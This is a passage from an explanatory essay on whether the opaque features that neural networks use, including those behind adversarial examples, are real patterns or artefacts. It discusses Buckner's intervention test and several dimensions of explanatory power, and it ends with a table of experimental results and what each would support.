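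Protein folding suits the test better than photographs do, because scientists want to control how proteins fold as well as predict it, for example to develop drugs. Suppose they used a network's "interaction fingerprints" to work out how much of certain helper molecules to add to produce a particular fold. If the protein then folded that way, this would be strong evidence that the fingerprints were more than artefacts. Even colour can pass the test, since a darker surface absorbs more heat from the sun, which matters in climate models.

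The test is hard to apply to photographs because changing a picture doesn't change what was in front of the camera. If we erase the ears from a photograph of a gibbon, the animal keeps its ears, but ears are still a real feature of gibbons. An adversarial perturbation also changes the score without changing the animal, so it can't show whether the pattern it exploits is real.

Suppose a network seems to rely on the fine texture of an animal's fur. To test this, we would have to trim the fur, photograph the animal again and see whether the feature changes. But an artefact triggered by the fur would change too, just as thinning the trees in the German forest might stop the auras. So we would also need to keep the fur the same and change the camera or the network. If the feature changes with the fur but not with the camera or network, it probably belongs to the fur.

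Some real features would fail Buckner's test even though we can manipulate them. Lowering a patient's fever with a drug doesn't cure the infection, but the fever is real and helps a doctor diagnose the infection. Likewise, the colour of a gibbon's fur may be a reliable sign of its species, although dyeing the fur wouldn't change the species. So passing the test is good evidence that a feature is real, but failing it proves little. Buckner accepts that the test may be too strict as a requirement, since scientists in some fields work with patterns that hold across many situations but that nobody can manipulate.

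### Several ways to be a good explanation

The published article leaves out the intervention test and gives more prominence to an idea that the preprint mentions only at the end. Philosophers of science distinguish several dimensions of explanatory power, and being easy for people to grasp is only one of them. Buckner lists four others that an inscrutable feature might satisfy:

- It keeps working when background conditions change.
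- It is precise.
- It is factually accurate.
- It fits well with the rest of what we know.

A scientist could accept a feature that nobody understands if it did well enough on the other dimensions. The features that ordinary networks used on tissue slides were too sensitive to background conditions. Rydberg's formula was precise but did not fit into a wider theory until Bohr explained it.

This approach is practical because researchers can apply it before they know where a feature comes from. But it helps them decide whether to use the feature, not whether the feature is an artefact. An artefact could do well on several dimensions, as the Doppler effect does when forecasters use it to measure the speed of rain, and a real pattern could do badly because it is faint and disappears under slightly different lighting. We still need to know a feature's origin to predict when it will fail, and finding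 that out takes evidence from several kinds of test.

| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is a containment | We can replace it with its useful part | Where the useful part comes from |
| Replacing a layer removes the feature | The network needs that layer to have the feature | Whether the layer created a pattern or detected one |
| Replacing a layer changes the feature's form in a way that researchers predicted, with the same photographs | The layer helps to produce the pattern | What in the photographs triggers it |
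| Attacks follow the overlaps between a network's directions | The network's compression contributes to its vulnerability | Why the features behind the attack are useful on new photographs |
| Adversarial examples transfer between architectures | The feature is more than a quirk of one network | Whether the networks share an artefact |
| The feature is useful for only one way of learning | Its usefulness depends on the method | Whether the method creates the pattern or selects it |
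| The feature appears with different cameras, image processing and ways of learning | It is probably a real pattern | Whether people could understand it |
| Changing the feature in the thing itself has the effects that researchers predicted | It is a real pattern that they can use for control | Little about its reality, though a failed test would not show that the feature is an artefact |
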